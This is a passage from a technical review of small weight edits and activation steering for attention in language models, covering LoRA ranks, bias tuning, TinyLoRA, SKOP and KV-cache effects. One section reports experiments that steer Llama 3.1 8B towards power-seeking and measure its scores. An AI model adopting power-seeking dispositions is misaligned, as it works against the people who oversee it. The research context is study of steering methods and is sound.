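Query-only test-time training also changes how a model attends by changing its weights, but the change lasts for only one context. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) uses this method for long texts. The model processes the whole text once and stores its keys and values. It then repeatedly samples a short span, predicts the next tokens in it, and updates only the query matrices by gradient descent. After a set number of steps, the adapted model answers the question.

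Keeping the keys and values fixed avoids most of the computation, because the model doesn't have to reprocess the text after each update. But the cached entries still come from the original weights, so the adapted queries fit that cache rather than the one the model would produce by reprocessing the text with the edited weights.

The update doesn't have a fixed low rank. The gradient for a query matrix is a sum of column-times-row products, one for each token in the span, so a plain gradient descent step on a span of 100 tokens can have a rank of up to 100. Later steps on other spans can raise the total update's rank further.

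The training signal also differs from those of the persistent edits because it doesn't describe a desired behaviour. *EASE-TTT* (2026) points out that predicting random spans adapts the model to the text without indicating which parts matter for the question. Two questions about different chapters of a book would lead to the same kind of training. The process starts again from the original query matrices for each new text.

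## How few parameters are enough?

A low-rank edit to attention has far fewer parameters than the model it changes, and a set of steering vectors has fewer still. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Its query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, but its key and value matrices each produce 1,024 numbers per token, because groups of query heads share keys and values. A rank-r edit has r parameters for each row and each column of the matrix it changes. In each layer, this comes to 8,192r for the queries, 8,192r for the outputs, and 5,120r each for the keys and values, or 26,624r in total.

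| Edit to Llama 3.1 8B | Numbers trained | Share of the model | Size at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value bias per layer | 32,768 | 0.0004% | 66 KB |
| One steering vector per layer | 131,072 | 0.0016% | 262 KB |
| Rank 1, queries only | 262,144 | 0.003% | 0.5 MB |
| Rank 1, all four matrices | 851,968 | 0.011% | 1.7 MB |
| Rank 8, all four matrices | 6,815,744 | 0.085% | 13.6 MB |
| Rank 16, all four matrices | 13,631,488 | 0.17% | 27.3 MB |

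The last row shows MetaSteer's adapter for this model. Adila and colleagues trained rank-8 steering adapters with about 0.04 per cent of the parameters, which places them between the rank-1 and rank-8 edits to all four matrices in size.

### Parameters, bytes and computation

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to other resource requirements. Storage, for example, depends on whether the operator merges the edit into the model's weights. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a rank-4 edit to the query and value matrices took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the model. Storing a hundred such edits alongside one shared model takes about 354 GB, while storing a hundred merged models takes 35 TB because each has its own full set of weights.

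A merged edit adds no computation at run time, while an unmerged one adds one multiplication per trained number for each token. A rank-1 edit to all four attention matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B therefore adds 0.85 million multiplications per token to the roughly 7.5 billion the model already does. The slowdown can be proportionally larger, because small operations use a graphics processor inefficiently. Hu and colleagues measured the slowdown from an older design, which inserts small extra layers that have to run in sequence. These layers had 11 million parameters, about 3 per cent of GPT-2 medium, but made the model 21 to 30 per cent slower on a single short input. A low-rank edit can run alongside the original multiplication, which avoids part of the slowdown.

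LoRA reduces the computation needed for training by only about a third. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiplications for an N-by-N matrix. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² per token: N² for the output, N² for the gradient of the input and N² for the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the last N² with about 6Nr, where r is the rank of the edit. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA needs 67 per cent of the computation of full fine-tuning. Memory use falls further because the optimiser stores no state for frozen weights. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut it from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

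### Where to spend a fixed budget

In 2021, Hu and colleagues compared ways of dividing 18 million trainable parameters among GPT-3's attention matrices. That was enough for rank 8 in one kind of matrix or rank 4 in two kinds. They tested each division on WikiSQL, which requires turning questions into database queries, and MultiNLI, which requires judging whether one sentence follows from another.

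With the same parameter budget, editing queries and keys together gave 71.4 per cent accuracy on WikiSQL, while editing either queries and values or all four attention matrices gave 73.7. Editing only the queries or only the keys did significantly worse. The differences on MultiNLI were small. Hu and colleagues concluded that it is better to edit more kinds of matrix at low rank than one kind at a higher rank. Many later papers edited only queries and values.

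One reason queries and keys make a poor pair is that their edits partly duplicate each other. Without rotary encoding, the logits depend on the two matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. *LORA-CRAFT* (2026) points out that multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix, and W_K by the transpose of that matrix's inverse, leaves this product unchanged. It therefore edits queries and values by default, choosing queries over keys because query weights vary more from layer to layer in the three models it examined. But the duplication is only partial when the edits are constrained, and editing all four attention matrices still improved accuracy.

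Thinking Machines questioned whether to edit attention at all. On Llama 3.1 8B, they trained rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices and rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, giving each set about 0.25 billion parameters. The attention adapters did clearly worse, and adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no further benefit. The result was the same for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, for a small set of reasoning examples, and for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

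Their tentative explanation is that the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on what a model learns early in fine-tuning. Attention holds only about 19 per cent of the weights in each transformer block of Llama 3.1 8B. This is evidence against using attention edits as a general substitute for fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against using them for steering, because the main experiments measured how well the adapters learned from large, varied collections of instructions and reasoning, not whether they could change one behaviour.

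### Training a single bias

Biases are the smallest set of parameters to train in an attention layer, and it matters a great deal which ones are trained. In *BEFT*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026) trained the query, key or value biases alone in several models, mostly on small datasets of, for example, 1,000 examples. The table gives their results for OPT-6.7B, an older open-weight model, on one test of sentiment (SST-2) and two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP).

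| Trained part | Share of the model | SST-2 | SQuAD | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.2 | 36.5 | 17.7 |
| Key biases | 0.002% | 61.2 | 37.4 | 16.8 |
| Query biases | 0.002% | 80.3 | 75.5 | 27.9 |
| Value biases | 0.002% | 95.2 | 86.9 | 32.4 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.06% | 95.1 | 85.7 | 31.1 |

The key biases had almost no effect, as expected from the softmax argument for a model without rotary encoding. The value biases matched LoRA with a thirtieth of the parameters.

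Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker result for query biases to how sharply attention is focused. A small increase ε in the logit of a token with attention weight a raises that weight by about a(1 − a)ε, which is 0.18ε when the weight is 0.24 but only 0.01ε when it is 0.99. A value bias bypasses the softmax and adds a constant to the head's output, so the best attention bias to train is in effect a steering vector.

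More training data can help the query bias catch up with the value bias. On SST-2 with BERT, a small model from 2018, the value bias scored 85.8 per cent and the query bias 80.0 with 1,000 examples, but the scores were 88.4 and 88.1 with the full training set. In models that share values between heads, like Llama, the value bias also has fewer parameters than a steering vector, with 1,024 per layer instead of 4,096.

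*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which is added to the residual stream at the end of the layer. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. The paper reports that these vectors, whose parameters number 0.0016 per cent of those in an 8-billion-parameter model, match full fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning. An earlier version reports slightly less favourable results, given here as percentage accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems after training on the same kind of problem.

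| Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The vectors recovered most of the gain on every model but fell 5 to 7 points short of full fine-tuning on three of them. LoRA closed between half and five-sixths of that gap. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to finer control over what the layers add, which fits the fact that a vector adds a constant while LoRA's edit depends on the input. The near-zero scores before training probably exaggerate how much the vectors improved reasoning. Only answers in a prescribed box counted as correct, so some of the gain may come from learning to use the box.

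### Thirteen parameters

An ordinary LoRA adapter can't have fewer parameters than one row and one column per matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, get below this limit by fixing the directions of the edit and training only how to combine them. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each weight matrix W with

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_u P_u)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V come from the r largest singular components of W, and each P is a fixed random r-by-r matrix. Only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trainable, and many weight matrices can share them. The main experiments use r = 2, so the edit to each attention and feed-forward matrix throughout the model has a rank of at most 2. Thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes, are enough to reconstruct the whole edit if the recipient has the original model and can regenerate the random matrices.

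The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems. AIME 2024 is a competition for strong school students.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 6,272 | 91.9 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 53.8 |
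| 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters achieved two-thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieved 87 per cent of it. The paper's best-known result, 91 per cent on GSM8K with 13 parameters, is less impressive than it sounds because the untrained model's score depends on the method of measurement. The untrained model scored 76 per cent in the experiment that produced this result, but 88.2 per cent in the table, which takes its untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from another paper. The gains on harder tests are better evidence.

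Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse than reinforcement learning at this size. Both started from 76 per cent, but supervised training reached 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91 and 95. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training has to store all the details of a worked solution, including many that have nothing to do with being right, such as its wording, while a reward carries far less information, all of it about success.

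Thinking Machines make a similar argument with numbers. A reward of right or wrong provides at most about one bit per attempt, so 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide at most about 320,000 bits. Earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a rank-1 edit to all four attention matrices in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B could hold 1.7 million bits, several times the most those rewards could provide. In Thinking Machines' experiments, rank-1 adapters on all the weight matrices matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

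But this estimate is an upper limit, and the actual requirement can be far lower. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, less than a thousandth of the estimate, so most of the rewards must have carried much the same information.

Reinforcement learning may not be essential, either. Syed edited Qwen3.5-0.8B with only 1,398 weights, using supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Because those answers are already in the model's usual wording, the edit has less to store. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on a model's own output.

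### Do queries and keys need more capacity?

The evidence that query-key edits need more parameters than value-output edits is weaker than it appears. Hu and colleagues repeated their GPT-3 experiment at different ranks and obtained these accuracies on WikiSQL.

| Edited matrices | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 68.8 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Queries and values | 73.4 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
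| All four | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

They note that queries alone need a higher rank. When they trained two rank-64 adapters from different random starts, the query edits shared more directions than the value edits did, which suggests that a query edit makes real use of more directions. But accuracy with queries alone stopped rising at rank 4. At rank 64, the query edit had 32 times as many parameters as the rank-1 edit to queries and values, yet its accuracy was still more than 3 points lower. Since extra capacity didn't close the gap, a more likely cause is that a query edit can only redistribute attention among values that are already there.

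Measurements of fully fine-tuned models suggest, if anything, that edits need many directions. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) subtracted the original weights of two models from their fine-tuned weights. The changes to the key and value matrices had full rank, while the change to one query matrix in a Mistral model had rank 2,308 out of a possible 4,096. However, rank counts every direction equally, however little it matters, so these figures don't show how many directions an edit needs.

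Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, gives a better measure for query edits. The theory starts with a full-rank query edit whose attention pattern somebody wants to reproduce. It weights each direction of that edit by how often the task's queries use it and how much it changes the logits of the task's keys. If T_r is the sum of the squared singular values left over after the r largest, some rank-r edit reproduces the attention weights with an average error of at most the smaller of T_r/4 and √(2T_r). (The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The bound assumes that queries and keys vary independently.)

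Suppose the weighted singular values are 2, 0.5 and 0.1. The bound is 1.07 with no edit, 0.065 at rank 1 and 0.0025 at rank 2, so a second direction might not be worth the extra parameters. If the task's queries have no component along a direction, its weighted value is zero, even if its singular value is the largest in the original edit. The softmax can reduce the required rank further, because once a token has nearly all the attention, its exact logit hardly matters.

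The weak part of the theory is its lower bound. In a plausible case, it can be about 20,000 times smaller than the upper bound, so it rarely proves that a given rank is too low. It also covers only the attention weights, and a head could reproduce those perfectly and still lack the values that a task requires.

With enough trainable parameters, changing only queries and keys can work well. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Pan, Wang and Yu, 2026) introduces DyPAM, which multiplies each pair of query or key dimensions by a factor between 0.85 and 1.15. The factor depends on the current token, through a rank-128 projection, and on fixed values for each head and layer. Averaged over seven arithmetic tests, Qwen3 8B scored 83.2 per cent with DyPAM and 80.4 with LoRA, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 68.0 with DyPAM and 59.7 with LoRA.

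DyPAM's lead over the best rival method was smaller, between 0.3 and 1.9 points on the three models tested. It trains 0.61 to 0.92 per cent of the parameters, hundreds of times the share that a value bias trains. DyPAM is not a fixed low-rank edit, because its factors change with every token and an operator can't merge them into the weights. Pan and colleagues did not apply the same scaling to the values, so their results don't show which side needs more parameters.

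### Selecting a behaviour and teaching new content

A small edit can be enough when the model already comes close to the desired behaviour. Suppose that partway through a solution, a model gives the word "So" a probability of 50 per cent and "Wait" 30 per cent, and that "Wait" would lead it to check its work. Adding 1 to the output score of "Wait" multiplies its odds by 2.7, which raises its probability to 54 per cent and makes it the first choice. The model then writes the rest of the solution using abilities it already has. The same change would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million word to less than three in a million.

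*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that, across several model families, reinforcement learning helped by reordering words the original model already favoured, at a small number of points where the model was uncertain. A method that uses less compute, training only at those points and on the model's own attempts, matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on mathematics.

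Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that 13 parameters were enough because the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Differences between models fit this theory. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's original training included similar problems. With fewer than five parameters, Llama barely improved. Larger models also needed fewer parameters than smaller ones. All these experiments were on mathematics, so the results may not carry over to changing a model's tone or its willingness to refuse.

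New content is harder to fit into a small edit. A rank-r edit to one matrix can change the matrix's output along only r directions, so it can't attach more than r independent outputs to new inputs. A steering vector adds the same vector whatever the input, so by itself it can't associate different names with different facts.

The number of parameters needed also depends on how much information the training data contains. Thinking Machines estimates that text contains roughly one bit per token that a model can't predict. Memorising 20 billion tokens would thus take up to 20 billion bits, while a rank-8 edit to all four attention matrices of Llama 3.1 8B can store about 14 million. Learning from text doesn't require memorising it, so the real shortfall is smaller. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) found that, at the usual low ranks, LoRA learned programming and mathematics much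 less well than full fine-tuning did, both from about 20 billion tokens of text and from about 100,000 prompts with answers.

On small and medium-sized datasets, Thinking Machines found no such gap as long as the adapters covered all the layers. With more data, low-rank adapters at first learned as fast as full fine-tuning and then slowed down, sooner at lower ranks. According to a theoretical result in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), N examples never require a rank much above √N in a simplified model of training. That is 10 for a hundred examples and 100 for ten thousand. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. They thought that retraining all the weights could certainly do better on a task in a language other than the one the model had learned.

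## Does the edit stay stable while the model runs?

An edit's strength depends on more than its number of parameters. With a large enough λ, a rank-one query edit can move nearly all of a head's attention to a few tokens. A weaker edit may look harmless in a single reply, but its effects could build up over a long conversation because later tokens keep attending to the keys and values in the KV cache.

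### How far a head's attention can move

Suppose an edit changes each of a head's logits by at most ε, up or down. If δ_ij is the change in the logit between tokens i and j, the new attention weight is

a'_ij = a_ij exp(δ_ij) / Σ_m a_im exp(δ_im).

The numerator changes by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The denominator was 1 before the edit and now lies in the same range. Each attention weight therefore changes by a factor between e^(−2ε) and e^(2ε), however long the context is.

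For an edit to the query matrix alone, ε is at most

λ ‖x_i‖ ‖AB‖ K / √d',

where ‖x_i‖ is the length of the input vector, ‖AB‖ is the largest factor by which AB can stretch a vector, and K is the length of the longest key. For a key edit, the longest input in the context replaces ‖x_i‖, and the length of the query replaces K. If an edit changes both matrices, the two limits add up, along with a third term that grows with λ². Rotary encoding makes no difference here, because rotations preserve length.

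For example, in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, normalisation typically gives the input a length of about √4,096 = 64. If the head has 128 dimensions, the longest key has length 20, and λAB multiplies a vector's length by at most 0.005, then ε is at most 64 × 0.005 × 20 / √128 ≈ 0.57, so no attention weight can change by more than a factor of 3.1. Doubling λ squares this limit, to 9.6.

The limit is usually pessimistic, since few inputs line up with the edit's directions. It also includes any shift shared by all the keys. Such a shift cancels in the softmax, so ε can be set to half the gap between the largest and smallest logit changes. In the three-token example, raising the third logit from 0 to 1 gives an ε of 0.5, so the token's weight can grow by a factor of at most 2.7. It actually rises from 0.090 to 0.212, a factor of 2.4.

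A similar limit applies to any group of tokens. If the group has a share M of the attention, its odds, M/(1 − M), change by a factor of at most e^(2ε). When ε is 0.5, a group with 80 per cent of the attention keeps at least about 60 per cent.

All this holds for one head whose other inputs stay the same. In the full model, the edit also changes the inputs to later layers, and the generated text becomes part of the model's input, so a small ε in every head does not guarantee that the whole model behaves normally.

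### Why more strength stops helping

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of increasing strength by multiplying steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight edits by a factor m, in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and one layer of Qwen2.5 7B. Each question had two matched answers, one expressing the target concept and one expressing its opposite.

Preference here is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and utility is the log-odds that the model gives either answer. For example, if the answers have probabilities of 3 and 1 per cent, the preference is log 3, or 1.10, and the utility is log(0.04/0.96), or −3.18. If stronger steering changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 per cent, the preference doubles to 2.20 but the utility falls to −4.60. One drawback is that a good answer in different words lowers the utility.

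The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of intervention. Preference rose almost linearly at first and then flattened. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as the intervention grew in either direction.

To explain this, Xu and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary text produces activations in a limited region, and that the later layers work reliably only in or near that region. A "validity" factor D(m) shrinks as steering pushes the activations out of the region. In their model, apart from constants, preference is proportional to (αm + β)D(m), where α measures how well the steering direction matches the concept and β is the starting preference. Utility depends only on D(m).

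In a simple case, D(m) = 1/√(1 + m²/4), α = 1 and β = 0.

| Strength m | Validity D(m) | Preference gain m·D(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 |

Going from 4 to 8 adds only 0.15 to the preference but nearly halves the validity.

The full formulas fitted the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters, and smooth curves are easy to fit, so the close fit is better evidence for the shape of the curves than for the explanation of them.

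The same analysis led to a training method, SPLIT, which keeps both answers probable and stops rewarding preference once it reaches a set margin. On AxBench, LoRA adapters for Qwen had a combined score of 1.64 when trained with SPLIT, compared with 1.40 for the better of two existing training methods. For Gemma, SPLIT scored slightly lower, at 1.64 compared with 1.65.

Xu and colleagues changed weights only in a feed-forward layer, and a query-key edit probably fails in a different way. It can make a head average the wrong values, but it can't push the head's output beyond the range of the values in the context, because the output is an average of those values however large the logits become.

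### Focus tokens and tail tokens

Luo and colleagues measured this kind of damage in query steering, where a fixed vector shifts every query. In their terms, a head's focus tokens are the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80 per cent of its attention without steering, and the rest are its tail tokens. On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, a head typically had fewer than 30 focus tokens.

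They then steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking while it worked on unrelated tasks. The table gives the share of cases in which the focus tokens lost at least a given amount of attention, with plain steering and with SKOP, which Luo and colleagues designed to prevent such losses. Each case is one head at one step of generation.

| Attention lost by focus tokens | Plain steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|
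| At least 10% | 31% | 10% |
| At least 15% | 22% | 4% |
| At least 25% | 10% | 1% |

The replies suggest that this attention rerouting can make a model miss information in the prompt. One problem stated that a pizza delivery cost $15 and asked for the total with a tip, but the steered model replied that it could not solve the problem because the cost of the pizza "is not provided". At a slightly higher strength, it wrongly reported missing information in 11 of 100 school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 75 to 53 per cent. With SKOP, it made this mistake once and its accuracy was 70 per cent, although its replies were almost as power-seeking (2.43 against 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 4).

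Query steering works only by changing attention, so removing every part of the steering vector that could change attention would also remove the steering effect. Luo and colleagues tried a partial remedy, removing only the main directions along which the keys differ from one another. Performance on ordinary tasks recovered, but removing directions that covered just 20 per cent of the variation in the keys was enough to eliminate most of the steering effect.

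SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections) instead protects only the balance between focus and tail tokens. The focus tokens' total attention can't fall unless the gap between some focus token's logit and some tail token's logit narrows. The method has four steps:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of mathematics, instructions, everyday reasoning and reading. In each head, record the keys of the focus and tail tokens.
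2. Subtract tail keys from focus keys, and find the main directions of these differences. Keep enough directions to cover 90 per cent of the differences' average squared length.
3. Remove the steering vector's components along those directions.
4. Use the corrected vector in the 20 per cent of heads where the original would disturb the balance most. Leave the original vector in the others.

Suppose a head has √d' = 2 and two focus tokens, whose keys are (3, 1) and (3, −1) with zeros in all other dimensions. Its one tail token has a key of zero, so the differences between focus and tail keys equal the focus keys. The first dimension accounts for 90 per cent of their squared length, so SKOP removes it, which changes a steering vector of (−1, 1) to (0, 1).

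| Vector added to the query | Logits | Attention weights | Total on focus tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.94 |
| (−1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.79 |
| (0, 1) | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.69, 0.25, 0.06 | 0.94 |

The corrected vector still changes where the head attends, but mainly by moving attention from one focus token to the other. Luo and colleagues suspect that most of SKOP's remaining steering effect comes from such shifts, though they did not isolate them.

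The next table gives their main results for Llama 3.1 8B. Ability is the average score on four tests of instruction-following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Power-seeking (1–4) | True and informative answers | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| Plain query steering | 2.55 | 66.1% | 26.6% |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9% | 55.5% |

Gemma 2 9B's average ability score was 57.0 per cent without steering, 24.8 with plain query steering and 50.0 with SKOP. Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength only for its steering effect, which makes plain steering look worse than it would in careful use. But SKOP also preserved ability better than plain steering across the range of strengths they tried.

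SKOP's benefit comes from more than making the vector smaller. Shortening the original vectors in the selected heads to the length of SKOP's gave about the same steering effect (64.5 per cent true and informative answers, against 64.1 with SKOP), but average accuracy on two ability tests was only 36.4 per cent, compared with 62.6 with SKOP. In another experiment, only the selected heads were steered, and each vector was split into the part that SKOP keeps and the part that it removes. The part it keeps produced 88 per cent of the full vector's steering effect and 21 per cent of its damage, while the part it removes produced 20 per cent of the effect and 63 per cent of the damage.

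Rerouting does more harm in long contexts. In another test, Llama had to find a fact hidden in a long text while a steering vector made it put its reply in quotation marks.

| Method | Fact found, 1,000 tokens | Fact found, 16,000 tokens | Quotation marks, 1,000 tokens | Quotation marks, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 100% | 97.8% | – | – |
| Plain query steering | 99.5% | 72.6% | 88.5% | 36.4% |
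| SKOP | 99.8% | 88.2% | 84.6% | 71.6% |

The longer text weakened both the steering and the model's ability to find the fact. SKOP reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. The test covers only one model and one formatting instruction.

### Building the constraint into a weight edit

SKOP's experiments all add vectors to queries at run time. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the query and key matrices of Llama 3.1 8B. Its average ability was only 34.2 per cent, and more training data reduced it further. They did not measure the adapter's attention, so rerouting may not be the cause, but a query-key edit can clearly do damage on a similar scale.

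The algebra suggests how to apply SKOP's constraint to such an edit, although this version is an inference and still needs testing. A query edit λAB changes the query at position i by λ(x_i A)B, which is always a combination of the rows of B. Let P be the projection that removes SKOP's protected directions. Replacing B with BP removes them from every possible change:

W'_Q = W_Q + λABP.

Projecting the edit with P does not increase its rank, and an operator can still merge it into the weights. If A and B are trained, it would make sense to keep P in the formula throughout, so that training can produce a useful edit within the constraint. Projecting the edit only after training might remove the part that makes it work.

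A key edit needs the constraint on its other factor, A, because it changes the gap between focus token a and tail token b in proportion to q_i · [(x_a − x_b)AB]. A designer would remove from A the main directions in which the inputs of focus and tail tokens differ. Without rotary encoding, constraining both edits also means the product term has little effect on the gap, because focus and tail keys then change by nearly the same amount.

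Rotary encoding complicates both query and key edits because a weight edit acts before the rotation. For a query edit, the designer could rotate each recorded key by its distance from the reading token before computing the differences. These differences may spread over more directions than the unrotated ones, which would leave fewer directions for steering. A key edit is harder to constrain because equal changes to two keys become unequal once the model rotates them through different angles.

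### Steered states in the KV cache

Even if an intervention does little harm at one token, it can affect later tokens through the key-value cache. A steering vector added at one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, and so changes the keys and values they cache. Later tokens attend to these altered entries and also receive the steering vector themselves.

*Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for a method called GCAD, calls this KV-cache contamination. In its persona experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary steering could look strong in a single turn while the model became less coherent over the conversation. Controlling the persona with a prompt alone remained stable in the same test, so the conversation's length alone could not explain the decline.

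GCAD measures what a system prompt contributes to the output of self-attention and adds a signal derived from that contribution, gated at each token. Average coherence drift improved from −18.6 with ordinary steering to −1.9 with GCAD, and trait expression at turn 10 rose from 78.0 to 93.1 per cent. These results are mildly encouraging for a value-output edit, which also acts on the output of attention. But GCAD changes the location, the signal and the gating together, so the results don't show that acting on the attention output is enough by itself.

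*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) avoids repeated additions. The model processes the prompt normally, the method changes the stored keys and values at one position, and the model then generates text without further intervention.

A rough calculation helps explain why build-up could be severe in some cases and negligible in others. Suppose steering shifts each token by 1, and reading the cache adds c times the average shift of earlier tokens. Over a long text, the average shift rises towards 1/(1 − c), which is 2 if c is 0.5 and 10 if c is 0.9. If c is 1 or more, it grows without limit. If only 4 per cent of tokens receive the vector, the average rises towards 0.04/(1 − c), which is 0.4 when c is 0.9. Real layers are not linear and nobody has measured c, but build-up should depend on both how often the model is steered and how later layers process the shift.

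Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared several methods over 20 turns with a persistent cache. For each method, they ran 30 conversations with Qwen3-8B on five concepts, with replies of up to 300 tokens. Their method, CCS, starts from the difference between the average activations for the target concept and for all concepts together. It then keeps only the directions along which the target varies more than the other concepts do, which filters out incidental features such as topic and style.

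The table gives the share of replies that expressed the concept, the share that were fluent, and the share that met both conditions. Each pair of figures compares the first three turns with the last three.

| Method | Concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Plain difference of averages | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
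| Unsteered | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

CCS and the plain difference use the same code to add a vector at every token, so steered states in the cache don't necessarily ruin a conversation. The choice of vector also matters. The plain vector made a third of replies disfluent at the start, and conversations often became repetitive later. With prompting, replies stayed fluent but expressed the concept less often.

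This test does not separate the effect of the cache from that of the text, because a steered model also reads its own steered words. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) does separate them. It adds a fixed vector at paragraph breaks to stop a reasoning model from repeatedly checking its work. The intervention is large, since the vector has the same norm as the activation it changes, but it affects only about 3 to 5 per cent of tokens.

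The effect did not fade over the course of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to 120 questions, mostly school mathematics. In the unsteered model, 46.8 per cent of the 31st to 50th paragraphs of the answers started with an expression of doubt such as "Wait", compared with 43.1 per cent with a random vector of the same length and none with steering. Repetition fell as the steered answers went on, so there was no sign of growing damage either.

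Vitenko then ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the vector and once without it. At tokens immediately after a steered paragraph break, the median probability ratio between the runs was 793. The probabilities of all other tokens could differ only because of the cache, and the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1 per cent of these tokens.

This is the most direct evidence that altered cache entries can be harmless, but the test conditions were favourable. The vector acted on few tokens and entered about 70 per cent of the way through the model, so most layers' entries stayed the same. The test also used single answers rather than multi-turn conversations.

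### When the edit produces every cached state

A persistent weight edit acts on every token, so it is more like steering at every token than like VERS. How much it changes the cache depends on which matrices it edits. Queries are not cached, so a query edit changes only the cache entries of later layers, through the head's output. A key or value edit also changes the entries in its own layer.

As long as the edit stays on, the cache entries are exactly those the edited model would compute if it processed the conversation again, so the cache doesn't mix edited and unedited states. The same is true of a steering vector added at every position, yet such a vector can still degrade a conversation. A consistent cache therefore doesn't rule out effects that build up gradually.

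Training may give a weight edit a further advantage. During training on whole examples, the model attends to edited keys and values throughout, so the loss includes their effect. If reading the cache doubles the total shift, training can produce a smaller edit to compensate. A steering vector calculated as a difference of averages doesn't get this correction, and neither does a calculated edit such as ThinkEdit.

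This correction covers only the kind of text in the training data. MetaSteer's preferred replies average about sixty words, while a conversation in the 20-turn test could contain up to 6,000 tokens of replies. MetaSteer also trains on replies from a fixed dataset, so training doesn't expose the edited model to its own mistakes.

*DIAL* (2026) deals with both the mistakes and the build-up, but with an adapter that intervenes at run time. The adapter trains on replies that the steered model generates and adjusts its intervention to the current activation h. It adds max(0, τ − u · h) times u, where u is the steering direction and τ is a threshold, then adjusts the length of the result. With a threshold of 5, it adds 2 along u to an activation whose component in that direction is 3, and nothing to one whose component is 6. It therefore adds nothing when steered entries in the cache have already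 moved a token's activation far enough.

A merged low-rank edit can't apply such a threshold, because its contribution is linear in its input. ThinkEdit is still limited because it removes a component from a head's output, and it can remove no more once that component is zero. An edit that adds a direction has no such limit. It will strengthen over the conversation if the text the edited model produces increases the features that trigger the edit, and it will fade if the topic moves away from those features.

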